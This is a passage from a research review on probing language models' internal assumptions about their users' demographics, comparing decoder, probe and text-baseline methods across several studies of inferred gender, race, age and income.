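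Which target is better depends on the purpose. The true attribute is better for studying privacy, where the concern is how much the activations reveal about the real person, whether or not the chatbot uses that information. Both targets matter for explaining unequal replies. The true attribute determines which group a person belongs to when auditors compare replies, while the assumed attribute is the possible cause of the difference. A chatbot that gives worse answers to users it classifies as poor will harm only those poor users it classifies correctly, and it will also harm richer users it misclassifies.

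### How to collect revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues work at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. To train a reader of revealed beliefs, they needed many examples in which a model's replies made its assumption about the user clear. They built one set of examples for Llama 3.1 8B and another for Llama 3.1 70B.

They began with 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For every value, a language model wrote background instructions that revealed it directly or indirectly, such as a statement that the user is a mother of two. It also wrote questions whose answers should depend on the attribute. One example pairs a statement that the user exercises a few times a month with the question of how many calories to eat per day.

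The Llama model answered each question twice. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged which value of the attribute each answer assumed, if any. The judge saw the options in ten different orders. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the N answers and m orders gives the revealed belief:

p(a) = (1 / Nm) × Σ pᵢⱼ(a)

In this formula, pᵢⱼ(a) is the probability that the judge gave to value a for answer i with the options in order j.

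Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the intended value was the most probable one and its probability was more than 0.01 higher than when the model answered the same question with no information about the user. The second condition rules out matches that merely reflect the model's defaults.

This filter removed most of the data. It kept 78,964 of about 399,000 candidates (20%) for the 8B model and 109,514 of about 422,000 (26%) for the 70B model. So even when the instructions revealed an attribute and the question was meant to draw on it, the reply usually showed no clear effect. Some of the questions were probably badly chosen, and the judge may have missed some effects. Still, the low rates suggest that a model may not act on every fact it has about its user.

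### A model that answers questions about activations

The researchers used the surviving examples to train what they call a decoder, a second language model that receives the chatbot's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary English. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this technique. A linear probe handles a single attribute, but a decoder can be asked questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", including questions about attributes that were absent from its training.

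The decoder starts as a copy of the chatbot. Its input is a row of question marks followed by the researchers' question, and the researchers replace the activations at the question marks with those they recorded from the chatbot. They then train the decoder to give the answer that matches the chatbot's revealed belief.

During training, the decoder received activations only from the user's question, such as the one about calories, and none from the instructions that described the user. The question contains no information about exercise, so if the decoder can determine how often the user exercises, the chatbot must have carried that information forward from the instructions while processing the question.

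Choi and colleagues used PRISM for the hardest test. Revealed beliefs were difficult to measure there because the follow-up question often determined the answer. For instance, when they asked the model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked, one for the fact box of a Wikipedia biography and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only with the 8B model. They kept the conversations in which both requests gave the same gender.

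On these conversations, the decoder identified the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot. It matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time. A linear probe trained on the true genders of PRISM users predicted that belief less accurately, even though it was trained on the same kind of conversation. This supports treating the user's true gender and the chatbot's belief about it as separate targets.

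The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe read only the last five tokens at one layer, while the decoder could read the user's entire last message. The 73% is also a modest result, given that the conversations were selected for consistency. In the excluded conversations, the chatbot's assumption about the user's gender changed with the request, and the model may have had no stable representation of it.

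For the 70B model, the researchers had to rely on users' true genders instead. The decoder was right in 47% of cases. When asked, the model was right in 26% of cases if it could answer freely and 6% if it had to choose from a list. Guessing would score far higher than 6%, so the model was probably avoiding the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But the decoder's 47% is also poor, and gives little reason to trust its reading of any individual user.

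### Does the decoder find what the chatbot uses?

Activations preserve much of the original text, and a decoder is a capable language model. It could therefore recover some of that text and draw its own conclusion about the user, even if the chatbot never did. Simple probes have this problem to a lesser degree. A decoder trained on the original *LatentQA* data, which was not specifically about users, did about as well on PRISM as the specialized one.

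Choi and colleagues therefore tested whether changing what the decoder reads also changes what the chatbot does. They used short first-person descriptions, written by language models, that imply a person's gender, country, occupation or religion. In one, the speaker can't start the day without kimchi stew. They then had the chatbot fill in a biographical fact box for each speaker.

In the first test, the researchers calculated which small changes to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They applied 20 rounds of these changes, put the edited activations back into the chatbot and checked what it wrote. The results depended on how the decoder was connected to the chatbot. Edits calculated with a decoder that read every layer usually shifted the chatbot's behaviour towards the target. As the edits grew, this decoder's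 readings tracked the shift closely for gender, but less closely for the other attributes.

Another version of the decoder read only a middle layer. It identified attributes about as well, but editing the activations to change the decoder's answer affected the chatbot much less. The same was true of a decoder that read an intermediate product of the attention heads. A decoder can therefore identify attributes accurately without having found the information the chatbot uses, or at least without having found it in a form that researchers can edit.

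The second test avoids a weakness of the first, in which the researchers used the decoder to design the edits it then had to read. They traced which units inside the chatbot most influenced the country it named, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning up the units for France made the chatbot more likely to write "France" for people from elsewhere. The decoder's answers shifted in the same direction and by a similar amount, although it had never trained on such edits. The version that read every layer and the version that read only a middle layer both passed.

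This is good evidence that the decoder responds to something the chatbot uses when it names a user's country. But the evidence comes from stereotyped descriptions rather than real conversations, and having the chatbot fill in a fact box is close to asking it outright what it assumes. It also doesn't show whether the same internal states affect the quality of advice.

Removing the filter from the training data made the decoder worse at reading activations but barely affected how well it controlled the chatbot. The researchers do not explain this result. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), also from Transluce, extends the approach by first reducing the activations to a small number of active concepts that researchers can inspect. After further training on Choi and colleagues' data, this decoder also identified user attributes, and it did better than both *LatentQA* and direct questioning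 across the study's tests.

### Beliefs from ordinary conversations

The Transluce training data state or imply the user's attributes in instructions that most real conversations lack. Holmov and colleagues wanted to learn from ordinary conversations instead. Their method doesn't require knowing who the users were, because its target is the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about them. They studied 13 attributes, including gender, education and income, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. About 27,000 of their examples came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and another 31,000 were prompts written to provoke unsafe replies.

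Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same model and leaves the parameters of both unchanged. The first copy reads the conversation. The second sees only a question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. A fitted matrix A compresses the first copy's activations h, taken at one layer and the last token, into a vector v of 128 numbers. A second matrix, B, turns v back into a full-length vector, which the researchers add to the second copy's activations h′:

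v = Ah

h′ → h′ + Bv

They then adjust A and B to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the second copy's answer probabilities and those the model gives when it has read the conversation. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The second copy never sees the conversation, so its only information about that user comes from the 128 numbers.

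Those numbers contain most of the information a linear probe can find. Probes that predicted the model's beliefs from v scored within 4 points of probes that used the full activations, which are 32 times as long. On natural conversations, macro F1 was 66 to 68 with v and 70 to 72 with the full activations.

For comparison, Holmov and colleagues also trained probes the way many earlier studies had. They made 15,000 examples by putting sentences that revealed an attribute in front of 100 ordinary requests. Probes trained on these scored 98 or 99 on new examples of the same kind, but only 39 to 43 on natural conversations, where the task was to predict the model's beliefs. Probes trained on the full activations from natural conversations lost less when tested on the artificial examples, scoring 58 to 72.

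The natural conversations differ from the artificial ones in both their wording and what counts as a correct answer, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Even so, a probe can be almost perfect on artificial users and still be of little use for finding out what a model assumes about an ordinary user.

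## Do probes read the model's view of the user, or only the wording?

Probes trained on role-played users reach accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The probes may be detecting the model's inference about what kind of person is writing. Or the activations may only preserve the user's words, in which case the probes may have learned which words are common in each group. *How High Is 0.6?*, by the independent researcher Pranjal Garg, proposes a way to measure how far a probe's score supports the first explanation, and applies it to the LLaMa2Chat-13B probes of Chen and colleagues.

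### The text floor and the headroom above it

Garg compares a probe's score with two reference points. One is the text floor, here the accuracy of a simple classifier that receives only the wording. The other is a ceiling, the highest accuracy that the whole conversation would allow. The ceiling can be below 1, because not even a perfect reader could tell the age of a user who has given no sign of it. Garg calls the gap between the two the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

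U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90. A probe with an accuracy of 0.75 then has a U of 0.5, meaning it achieves half of the possible improvement over using the wording alone. If the floor were 0.75, the same probe would have a U of 0.

To measure how well wording alone predicts a user's attributes, Garg used the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute. For each conversation, Garg counted the words, pairs of neighbouring words and sequences of two to four characters, giving less weight to items that occur in most conversations. Garg then trained classifiers on the counts from 80% of the conversations and used them to predict the attribute for the rest. The classifiers didn't use a language model, so they had no prior knowledge of what any word means.

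The table compares the floors with Chen and colleagues' two sets of probes, with and without the added sentence about the user.

| Attribute | Guessing | Text floor (95% interval) | Probe after the added sentence | Probe at the end of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
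| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1, the highest value possible. For gender, the probe after the added sentence gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Working from unrounded figures, Garg gets 0.27. For education, the probe did slightly worse than the word counts, so U is negative:

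U = (0.96 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = −0.01 / 0.03 = −0.33

The unrounded figure is −0.24. Rounding has a large effect here because U is unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. The true floor for gender could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put U anywhere from 0.45 to 0. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores in this case. All four probes that used the added sentence fall within the floor's 95% interval. The four that did not, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, all fall below the floor itself.

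If the real ceiling is below 1, U for gender should be higher than 0.27. But a better text classifier would raise the floor and lower U.

### What a score at the floor means

Garg concludes that we cannot tell from the published accuracies whether the model has a user model. Chen and colleagues asked language models to write as, for example, an older adult, so the wording reveals the attribute by design. A probe could score about 0.98 on such text whether the model had a detailed picture of its user or only kept track of the words.

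*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a model's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence itself, because the model computes the representation from the sentence. Looking in the activations for information that is absent from the text would therefore be a mistake. The text floor measures only what a simple classifier can learn from a few thousand labelled examples. A user who mentions buying a first house in the year the Berlin Wall fell must now be over fifty. Word counts are of little use for extracting that information from the text, but a language model that knows the date could do so easily. Such inferences would show up in the headroom.

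Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the probe and the text classifier rely on the same evidence, since they may be right about different users. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a check in which researchers train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations. The improvement from the first probe to the second is what the activations add. Garg shows that, with unlimited data, comparing two separate scores can understate this improvement but never overstate it. It can understate it because a model may discard some of the wording that the text classifier uses. The activations could therefore add something about education even though U is negative. Garg relied on the probes' published scores and did not run the combined test for user attributes.

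Garg looked for the source of the cues by giving some classifiers only the user's messages. These did about as well as classifiers given the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes, not in the chatbot's replies. Garg then trained classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat. Their scores dropped to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. Garg infers from this drop that part of the cue is the style of the model playing the user.

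That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. It fits gender less well, because classifiers trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations reached only 0.77. Most of the drop for gender must therefore have some other cause, probably that these conversations contain fewer signs of gender. LLaMa2Chat's conversations would be a better test for gender, because a probe trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations would have headroom of 0.24 there, three times as much as in the pooled data. Garg gives no probe scores for that split.

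Some probes pass the test easily. Garg also examined other researchers' probes, which predict whether a statement is true from the activations of Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97 and a text classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing. With a ceiling of 1, that is a U of 0.94. Nothing the classifier learns from the wording of number comparisons helps it judge translations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where they did significantly better than a classifier based on word statistics.

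In other cases the margin is small. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering or overly agreeable replies beat a text classifier by 0.03 to 0.08 AUC in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma-3-12B. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a written description conveyed, compared with 54.6% for a text classifier. The probe therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the text classifier and perfect accuracy. Small margins are not unique to user attributes, although text classifiers score unusually high on those attributes.

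*It's How You Ask* (2026) suggests that style can be easier to read from activations than more direct evidence about the user. It used about 2,000 texts that combined a writing style associated with women or men and a signature with a woman's or man's name. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the style with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name, which most people would treat as the better clue, with an accuracy of 0.717. Both probes were most accurate at the fifth of 28 layers, which is early enough that the activations probably still follow the wording closely.

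### Low scores on real conversations

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the wording is informative only if the classifier falls well short of the best achievable accuracy. In role-played conversations, the classifier almost reaches it. In real ones, the best achievable accuracy may be little better than the classifier's, because people say so little about themselves that no reader could infer their attributes.

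A low score on real conversations therefore does not prove that the user model is poor. Garg demonstrates this with small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the ceiling can be calculated exactly. When Garg made the studies less informative, the share of variation a probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. This suggests that the model was using the available information about as well as before.

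This bears on the weak results that Neplenbroek and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on real conversations. Macro F1 was about 40 at best, or about 70 when the probe chose between two groups. For some attributes, the two groups were extremes. In PRISM, for example, the probes had to separate users aged 18 to 24 from users over 55, and people with at most a secondary education from people with graduate degrees.

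Neplenbroek and colleagues did not compare these scores with a text floor, so a score of 70 is hard to interpret. If word counts alone scored 50 and the best possible reader 75, the probe would have recovered 80% of the headroom between them, but if word counts also scored 70, it would have recovered none. The second case is quite possible because different groups choose different subjects. For example, younger PRISM users talk more about looking for a job, so a probe that detected only the topic would predict age with some success. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic also predicts the models' advice better than the user's group does.

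The results from Kimi K2.6, the more capable model that received the PRISM conversations as text, give a rough idea of how little the text reveals about users. Kimi named the right ethnicity in 68.4% of conversations, whereas answering "White" every time would have been right in 73.2%. For age, it scored 50.5%, against 52.8% for always giving the most common answer, and it never placed a user in the oldest group. It modestly beat the most common answer for gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). Higher accuracy may be possible from the text alone, because Neplenbroek and colleagues turned off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning, and Kimi had no labelled examples from which to learn how PRISM users write.

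For English proficiency, which both Kimi and the probes predicted best, it is especially hard to tell whether a probe detects the user or the wording. Limited English is largely a matter of how a person writes, whereas retirement is a fact about their life that they may not mention. A text classifier should therefore predict English proficiency well, leaving little room for a probe to do better. And if a chatbot gives worse answers to users with limited English, it might be responding to an awkward sentence without forming any view of the writer.

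### What models assume by default

A model may fall back on a default assumption about the user when a conversation contains few clues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this for race with Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2. They took questions about symptoms, salaries and legal rights from the audit by Kearney and colleagues and indicated that the user was Black or White through a direct statement, a first name or an earlier conversation by a real person. For Black users, they also tried rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak. They then asked each model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race.

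With no signal, Llama and OLMo-2 answered "White" for nearly every question, while GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown". The next table shows how often each model identified a user as Black when the signal indicated that they were Black. The ranges for first names come from three lists of names.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
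| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot their race. Its result is consistent with the low scores on PRISM, the source of some of these earlier conversations, and extends the finding to a commercial model that outsiders cannot probe. But a model's answer to a direct question about race is weak evidence of what it has inferred. GPT-5.2 could have answered "Unknown" because its training discourages guessing, and Tonneau and colleagues warn that such answers may depend on how the researcher frames the task.

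Holmov and colleagues found similar defaults in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They averaged the user vectors from all their conversations and applied probes to the average to get a description of the typical user. In all three models, that user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-intentioned, though the probes gave high confidence only for the good intentions. When asked about individual users, Llama described 94% of them as having been to university. The real figure is unknown because the conversations don't include information about their writers, but a description that almost never varies can't be sensitive to the person writing.

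### Probes trained on stated attributes

Training a probe on users who plainly state an attribute could be more misleading than training it on role-played users. Holmov and colleagues trained a probe on such explicit statements for Llama-3.1-8B, and its macro F1 dropped from 99 to 43 on natural conversations, not far above the 34 expected from guessing. The probe trained on the model's own beliefs scored 70. The two probes' AUCs were 0.66 and 0.92, respectively, where 0.5 is chance.

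The researchers conclude that a direct statement may produce a different representation from the one that forms in natural conversation. Their test design suggests a simpler reason for at least part of the drop. They wrote only four fixed sentences for each value of each attribute, such as "I don't have much money" for low income. They held out 30 of the 100 requests that followed these sentences for testing, but none of the sentences themselves. The probe could therefore have scored 99 by recognizing sentences from its training data, which rarely occur in natural conversations.

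A text classifier would almost certainly have scored close to 100 on the artificial examples too, leaving the probe no room to outperform it. The score of 99 is therefore almost no evidence of a user model, and the score of 43 doesn't show that the model lacks one. Together, the two scores are a good reason to distrust any probe whose accuracy comes only from stated attributes.

The score of 70 does not settle Garg's objection, even though those probes learned from natural text and from the model's own beliefs. Holmov and colleagues compared them with probes fitted to random vectors, which scored 32, but reported no text floor. The model forms its beliefs from the user's words, so a classifier that counts words should be able to predict many of them. If Llama answered "university" whenever a message contained computer code, a classifier could learn that rule without access to Llama's activations.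 The belief would be real, but a probe that was only as accurate as the classifier might be detecting the code that led to it.

### Can a wrong belief still matter?

Holmov and colleagues argue that accuracy about the user is the wrong test, because a model's belief can be false and still drive its replies. This is a good reply to the low scores on real users. The probes and Kimi failed to identify people's true attributes, but a chatbot that takes nearly everyone for a White university graduate still has a definite view of its users. Such a chatbot could serve some people badly without discriminating, simply because it failed to detect their attributes. For example, an explanation of technical terms pitched at a graduate may be useless to someone who left school at fourteen.

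Tonneau and colleagues provide some evidence that models' answers depend on what they infer about the user. They compared answers to the same question, using a statistical model to separate the effect of the race the researchers signalled from the effect of the race the chatbot inferred. Llama recommended salaries $427 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, and GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher. Signalled race had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in either model. Inferred race made a significant difference in seven of the nine combinations of model and question type.

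But the reply doesn't show that the high scores on role-played users reflect anything more than wording. It changes what a probe should predict from the user's true attribute to the model's belief, and the wording of those conversations reveals both. If a message is full of references to grandchildren and pensions, the model will probably infer that the user is old, but a text classifier could also predict this from the words alone.

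It also doesn't show that the belief existed before anyone asked about it. Holmov and colleagues asked about each attribute in several versions, changing the phrasing and the order of the options. On average, the most common answer for a given user came up in 72% to 78% of the versions. For whether the user meant well, that figure was 92% to 95%. A model may have a settled view of a user's intentions but make up an answer about their income when asked.

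A false belief does not explain a bad reply just because it is false. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so it leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria. An explanation must also include how the system uses the information. If Llama wrongly assumes that a user is White and then gives poor legal advice, the assumption explains the poor advice only if the advice would have been different without it.

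OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed either of the other models' answers. Compared with the same questions in standard English, Black users who wrote in dialect were 4% and 8% more likely to get a favourable answer on two of the three types of question, and their figures on the third were 8% lower. The obvious explanation is that OLMo-2 responded to the language itself. It might have inferred race without reporting it, but showing that would require evidence from its activations.

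Other results from the same experiment also count against the idea that a single internal estimate of race governs the answers. A name, a dialect and a statement that all pointed to a Black user should then have shifted the answers similarly, but the correlation between those shifts averaged only 0.66. When the researchers used the same kind of signal for Black and White users, the correlation was 0.98, so the kind of signal mattered more than the race it indicated. The text's readability, measured by sentence and word length, had a significant effect in all nine combinations. In eight of the nine, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

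A better test of probes would use conversations whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for a different property, the capabilities a model needs to carry out a request. It tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B with 220 misleadingly worded requests. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text classifiers, including one based on sentence embeddings. Sentence embeddings capture more of the meaning than word counts do.

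For user attributes, such a test might include a 20-year-old who asks how her grandfather should draw his pension. A text classifier that had learned to associate pensions with old age would misclassify her as old. The researchers would also have to find out how old the chatbot assumes she is, for example by asking it later in the conversation to recommend an exercise routine. If it suggests gentle exercises for older adults, a probe that reads the model's view of the user should classify her as old, even though she is 20. A probe that gives her real age has found information the chatbot did not use in its recommendation.

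## Which cues change a model's estimate of its user?

To find out what a probe responds to, researchers can change one feature of a message and keep the rest the same. They might compare "How do I get a red wine stain out of a carpet?" with the same question followed by a smiling emoji. Researchers call two such messages a minimal pair. Any difference between the probe's two outputs comes from that edit.

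*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong from August 2026, applies this method to Llama-3.2-3B. Its author made ten kinds of edit, one at a time, to 48 neutral messages on subjects such as cooking, travel and money, which gave 520 pairs. Probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues then estimated the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from each version.

The post measures changes in logits, which the logistic function converts to probabilities. For a neutral question, the gender probe gave a logit of 2.75, or a 94% probability that the writer was male. Adding an emoji moved the gender reading by 0.62 logits on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. A shift of 0.62 toward female would lower 2.75 to 2.13, or 89%, so the average emoji is far from enough to change the classification of a typical message.

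Even so, one emoji changed the model's estimate of the user's gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Either the estimates for those messages must have started closer to 50%, or the emoji had an unusually large effect on them. In a question about staying calm during turbulence, the emoji moved the estimate from 88% male to 90% female, a shift of about 4.2 logits, which is almost seven times the average.

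| Edit | Estimate | Pairs in which the estimate changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an emoji | Gender | 15% (always male to female) |
| Adding an emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% |
| Adding an emoji | Mood | 50% |
| Adding luxury wording, such as "five-star" | Socioeconomic status | 6 of 10 |
| Adding budget wording, such as "cheapest" | Socioeconomic status | 1 of 16 |
| Adding typos | Education | 8% (downwards, with one exception) |
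| Using only lowercase or removing punctuation | Education | 7% (downwards) |

More complex grammar raised the education estimate by around 17%. Expanding contractions or switching to British spelling had almost no effect on any of the five readings. Spelling could still matter to a chatbot, because it mainly suggests the user's country, which none of these probes measures.

The percentages are rough. There were about 50 pairs for each kind of edit on average, so 8% amounts to around four messages.

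The author also traced how the effects of the edits moved through the model by copying activations from one version of a message into the other, layer by layer. In the early layers, the information about an emoji stayed near the emoji. By about layer 16 of 28, it had typically reached the end of the message, where the probe reads. Moving the emoji to the middle of the message preserved 89% of its effect.

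The effects ranked in a similar order in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, for which the author trained new probes, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original model. Their sizes varied more: relative to random edits, the emoji's effect on the gender estimate was less than half as large in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as in Gemma-2-9B and the original model.

All four sets of probes probably learned from the same role-played conversations, which makes their agreement less reassuring. If the women in those conversations used more emojis, any probe, or even a classifier that only counted words, would learn to associate emojis with women.

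### Stereotyped interests

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) largely avoid this problem by using a different kind of probe. They tested whether models infer a user's group from interests stereotypically associated with it. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, mostly from social science articles. For example, they used miso soup as a cue for Asian users, beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers.

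The researchers inserted these items into fixed sentences to build 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The user began each conversation by either stating their group or just saying hello. Over the next six rounds, they asked for advice about either stereotyped items or neutral ones such as bread and water.

They trained the probes only on the introductions, with "no information" as one of the possible answers. The introductions never mentioned miso soup, so the probes could not have learned to associate it with Asian users. If the probes' estimate of race changes after a user mentions miso soup, the association must come from the language model.

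The next table shows how often the probes assigned users to a group after six rounds when the users had not stated their group. In each cell, the first figure is for neutral conversations and the second is for conversations about items stereotypically associated with that group.

| Group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
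| Black | 28% → 87% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| Female | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Male | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |
| Teenager | 0% → 42% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
| Low income | 77% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The probe readings changed a great deal for Gemma, moderately for Llama and hardly at all for OLMo. Low-income users are the group most relevant to unequal service, but the evidence for this group is weak. Gemma's probe already classified the user as low-income in most neutral conversations, while Llama's and OLMo's probes never did.

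A change in the reading could still reflect the subject of the conversation rather than the user. A model may represent miso soup as Asian without assuming that the person eating it is. The models' answers help distinguish the two. When users asked directly what their race or gender was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when users made requests that depended on their background, such as a story about a festival from their culture, Llama mentioned a Hispanic identity in 34% of answers after stereotypically Hispanic conversations, and in none after neutral ones. Some of these stories may have reused the food mentioned earlier, but they also attributed a culture to the user.

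In another set of conversations, the user stated one identity and then talked about interests associated with a different one. Llama's race readings were often stable. For example, when users said they were Black and then mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe still classified them as Black 99% of the time. Gender readings were less stable. The probe identified women correctly in 91% of neutral conversations but in only 55% of those about stereotypically male interests.

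Probe readings from Gemma often contradicted what users had said about themselves. Among users who said they were Black and mentioned Asian items, the probe classed 66% as Asian and 34% as Black. Gemma's answers also changed, but less. For non-binary users, the share of answers that mentioned only a male identity rose from 3% to 23% after stereotypically male conversations. The probe agreed with stated income more often, and still classed 90% of self-described low-income users as low-income when they talked about expensive tastes.

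### Is the default user real?

The gender readings in *What gives you away* started from a strong male default, with a neutral reading of 94% male. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to about 50%. Both phrases moved the reading by 2.75 logits, but the mother's phrase only cancelled the default, leaving male and female about equally likely. If the model really assumes that its users are men, women have to provide more evidence than men before it identifies their gender correctly.

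A commenter objected that the default might come from the probe rather than the model. The probe would then reliably show which way a cue moves the estimate, but not where the estimate starts. The author replied that the probe was trained on equal numbers of men and women, so it should not favour either. The author also asked the model whether the user was male or female after one neutral message, and it answered "male" 78% of the time. In further checks the probe's figure was 85%, and the author accepted that the probe might add some bias.

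A balanced training set prevents a probe from favouring one gender on conversations like those in the set, but the probe could still favour one on a single neutral question, which is unlike a long conversation with a role-played user. The model's answer to the direct question is better evidence, although the question didn't allow "unknown" as an answer.

Another odd result suggests that the probe responds partly to individual words. It gave "My husband and I" a slightly higher male score (97%) than "My wife and I" (95%). The author found that mentioning a man or a woman tends to shift the estimate towards that person's gender, although the probe correctly classified the writer of "I have a husband" as female.

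Different methods also find different default user genders in the same model. The probes that Holmov and colleagues applied to Llama-3.1-8B classified its typical user as male. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead gave the model the opening "I think the gender of this user is" and checked which group's name was the most likely continuation. After neutral conversations, it was always a word for a woman. Their probe, which had a "no information" option, classified fewer than 1% of the same users as male or female.

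The results for race are similarly contradictory. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo-2 7B about users who had given no sign of their race, it answered "White" for nearly all of them. In the sentence-completion test, OLMo-2 gave the highest probability to a word for a Black person in 94% of neutral conversations. A word's probability depends on both the model's estimate of the user and how often the word follows such a phrase in ordinary text.

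Models' default guesses about age look even less plausible. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that Llama-3.2-3B overwhelmingly chose "child" when asked for a user's age group, regardless of the conversation. "Child" was the first option in the question, and the author did not rotate the order. But the age probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* also drifted to "child" in 100% of Gemma's neutral conversations and 90% of Llama's, although nothing in them suggested that the user was a child.

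A default estimate of the user found by one method is therefore weak evidence about the model. Changes in the estimate between two versions of a message are more reliable, because a constant bias in the probe cancels out when the two are compared.

### One identity, several cues

Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of the same race can shift a model's answers in different ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared cues across more attributes and tasks in seven models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The study did not examine the models' activations.

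The researchers signalled age, gender or race in six ways. In four, they gave a typical name or stated the attribute, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). In the other two, they supplied earlier conversations, written by real people in one case and by language models in the other. The models then answered 1,666 questions, including requests for advice, medical claims to check and personal disputes to judge.

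Across all the questions, the answers under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but most of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. A model that rejects a false medical claim will usually do so whoever asks, so the answers correlate highly even if the small differences between groups under one cue are unrelated to those under the other.

Those differences depended heavily on the cue. The researchers looked for significant gaps between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found gaps in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue was a real person's earlier conversations, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. Another cue produced exactly the same gaps in only two of the nine combinations where earlier conversations produced any.

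Some effects appeared only when users stated the attribute. When users stated their age, for example, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often. On personal disputes and political writing, the difference between responses to Black and White users reversed depending on whether users stated their race or an earlier conversation suggested it.

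Weeber and colleagues infer that models don't connect a user's conversations, or even their name, to the internal representation that a direct statement activates. The reversals are consistent with this, but the models may instead have been reacting to the topics of the conversations. Each group was represented by only five real conversations, and the researchers did not match topics across groups.

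Tonneau and colleagues counted how often a single cue contradicted the direction that most cues agreed on. This happened in 32% of comparisons for race and 23% for gender. An auditor who used only names could therefore report no bias in a model that treats people differently because of how they write.

### How estimates change during a conversation

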